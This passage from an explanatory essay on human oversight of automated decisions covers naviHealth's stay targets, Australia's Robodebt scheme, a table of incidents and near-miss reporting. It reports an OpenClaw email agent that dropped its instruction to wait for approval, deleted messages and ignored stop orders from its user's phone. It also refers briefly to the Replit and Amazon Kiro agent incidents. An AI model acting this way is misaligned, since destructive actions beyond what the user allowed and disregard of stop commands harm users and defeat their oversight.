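Suppose the company applied such a target to a case manager's whole caseload of 20 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days. The total is 400 days, so a 3% margin allows 12 extra days and a 1% margin allows four. If one patient needs another week, a case manager working to the 1% target must send others home early or miss the target. The case manager can still disagree with the algorithm, but doing so for one patient leaves less room to do so for the other 19.

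The earlier calculation of when a refusal is worthwhile assumed that refusing would mean an hour of paperwork for the reviewer, but here it could mean losing their job. Training case managers to recognize bad predictions might only make the work more distressing, because they would notice more mistakes that they could not correct without risking their jobs.

UnitedHealth said that nH Predict was a guide to the care a patient might need and that it did not use the tool to make coverage decisions, which it based on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. Physicians, not case managers, made the final decision to deny coverage. This could all be true without contradicting STAT's reporting, because a tool with no formal authority still influences decisions if managers judge staff by how closely they match its predictions, and physicians rely partly on what case managers have written.

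Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They alleged that the company knew the algorithm was often wrong and expected few patients to appeal. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. As in the Cigna case, the court has not ruled on whether the allegations are true.

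Since 2024, federal rules have required private Medicare plans to base coverage decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, and the agency that runs Medicare has said that an algorithm's prediction alone is not enough. A California law in force since January 2025 requires a licensed professional to decide whether care is medically necessary. These rules would achieve little if professionals simply signed off on the software's decisions. To prevent this, regulators would have to ask how many cases each professional handles and what happens to those who often disagree with the software.

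### A welfare system that removed the checkers

Australia's Robodebt scheme went further and removed most of the human work. It looked for welfare overpayments by comparing the income recipients reported every two weeks with annual figures from the tax office. The calculation was simple and involved no AI. If a person did not explain a difference, the system could spread the annual income evenly over the year and demand repayment.

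This method produces false debts whenever income is uneven. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while claiming benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation assigns them A$13,000 of income for the 13 fortnights when they earned nothing.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated about 20,000 such differences a year and could ask employers for records. At its peak, the scheme started about that many cases a week. The welfare agency did this by requiring recipients to prove that a debt was wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old. The government had already budgeted for more than A$1 billion in savings, so an official who wanted to restore the manual checks would have had to explain where else to find the money.

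The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal." Its report shows that government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the averaging method did not comply with the law. In 2017 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, wrote to the head of her department about the false debts, but the scheme continued.

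Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, had more formal authority than Taylor. In 2017 he ruled in several cases that the averaging method did not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other recipients could not rely on them. Carney's rulings therefore changed the outcome only for the people whose appeals he heard. An agency that checked only whether it had complied with each ruling would have found nothing wrong.

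An outside investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017 did not stop Robodebt either. The commission found that the departments had misled the ombudsman. Like the reviewers at NASA, the ombudsman depended on information from the organization under review.

The government abandoned the averaging method in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a case in the Federal Court. The court could bind the government, unlike the compliance officer, and it acted in public, unlike the tribunal. By then, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people under the scheme, according to the judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021. The government refunded what people had paid and added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

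Recipients bore the burden of the system's mistakes for years before the Royal Commission criticized senior officials and several former ministers, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister. Morrison rejected the findings against him as wrong and unsubstantiated. In 2024, a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct.

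### Decisions that came before the review

Most of the people closest to these systems could object to something. The table compares their position with that of people who could have prevented the harm more reliably.

| Case | Person nearest the decision | Who could have prevented the harm | Who received the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Kiro | The engineer using the agent | Whoever set the engineer's permissions and waived the second approval | Amazon blamed "user error"; some employees blamed the unsupervised use of agents |
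| Replit | Lemkin, the customer | Replit, by separating live data from test data | Replit |
| False police tip | Nobody identified publicly | Anthropic staff who designed the test | Anthropic |
| Cigna | Company doctors | Managers who designed and staffed the review | Cigna, in a continuing dispute |
| naviHealth | Case managers and physicians | Managers who set the target | UnitedHealth, in a continuing dispute |
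| Robodebt | Welfare recipients and compliance officers | Ministers and senior officials | At first recipients, later ministers and officials |

Public blame mostly fell on the organization or its leaders, except in Amazon's account. This seems to contradict Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, but journalists, judges or a public inquiry examined these cases in detail and had documents about targets and staffing. A smaller incident, such as a bookkeeper approving one fraudulent invoice, would probably get only an internal review, which may never request such documents.

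The cases also differ in what the person closest to the system lacked. Lemkin had time and attention but could not enforce his order. Cigna's doctors had the authority and presumably the medical knowledge, but no time. The naviHealth case managers had some discretion but an incentive not to use it. An additional sign-off would not have fixed any of these problems, but Amazon reportedly responded to its outages in March by requiring one. Its peer review for access to live systems was a better measure because it added a check before someone gained the power to do damage.

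Hindsight makes all of this look more obvious than it was. Thousands of engineers may have had overly broad permissions for years without an accident, and reporters would not have written about them. The cases show how settings and targets can make oversight fail, but not how often this happens.

### When a person did stop the agent

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, stopped an agent in February 2026 after it had done some damage. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, to her email and asked it to suggest messages to delete and to wait for her approval. It had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and when the agent condensed its record of the conversation to save space, it lost her instruction to wait.

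Yue wrote in posts on X that the agent began deleting messages and kept going when she sent orders to stop from her phone, so she ran to the computer and ended the program there. She later called trusting the agent after the test a beginner's mistake.

She succeeded because she had several advantages at once that workplaces often separate. The agent's messages appeared on her phone as it worked, so she saw the problem within minutes. The inbox was hers, so she knew at once that the deletions were wrong. She could reach the machine and switch it off without anyone's permission, and no manager was measuring how many emails she cleared. The wholesaler's bookkeeper would have recognized a bad payment just as quickly but would then have had to find the IT administrator.

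Even this case became public only because it nearly went badly wrong and Yue chose to post about it. If she had noticed the first deletion and closed the program, she would have had little to tell. Companies have even less reason to announce that an employee caught their agent making a mistake, since customers might remember only the mistake.

Suppose, for example, that agents at 1,000 firms each attempt one disastrous action a year, and reporters learn of one in ten disasters. If overseers stop 90% of the attempts, the public reads about ten disasters. If they stop only 10%, it reads about 90. In both cases, every published story is about an overseer who failed or had no chance to step in. Readers could learn something about overseers from the number of stories only if they also knew the number of attempts.

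Aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system in which pilots and others report near misses, and the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. The wholesaler could do something similar on one page. Whoever stopped a payment would record what they noticed, whom they had to ask and how long it took. If the bookkeeper wrote three times in a month that the IT administrator had not answered the phone, the firm would know which permission to change before it lost any money.
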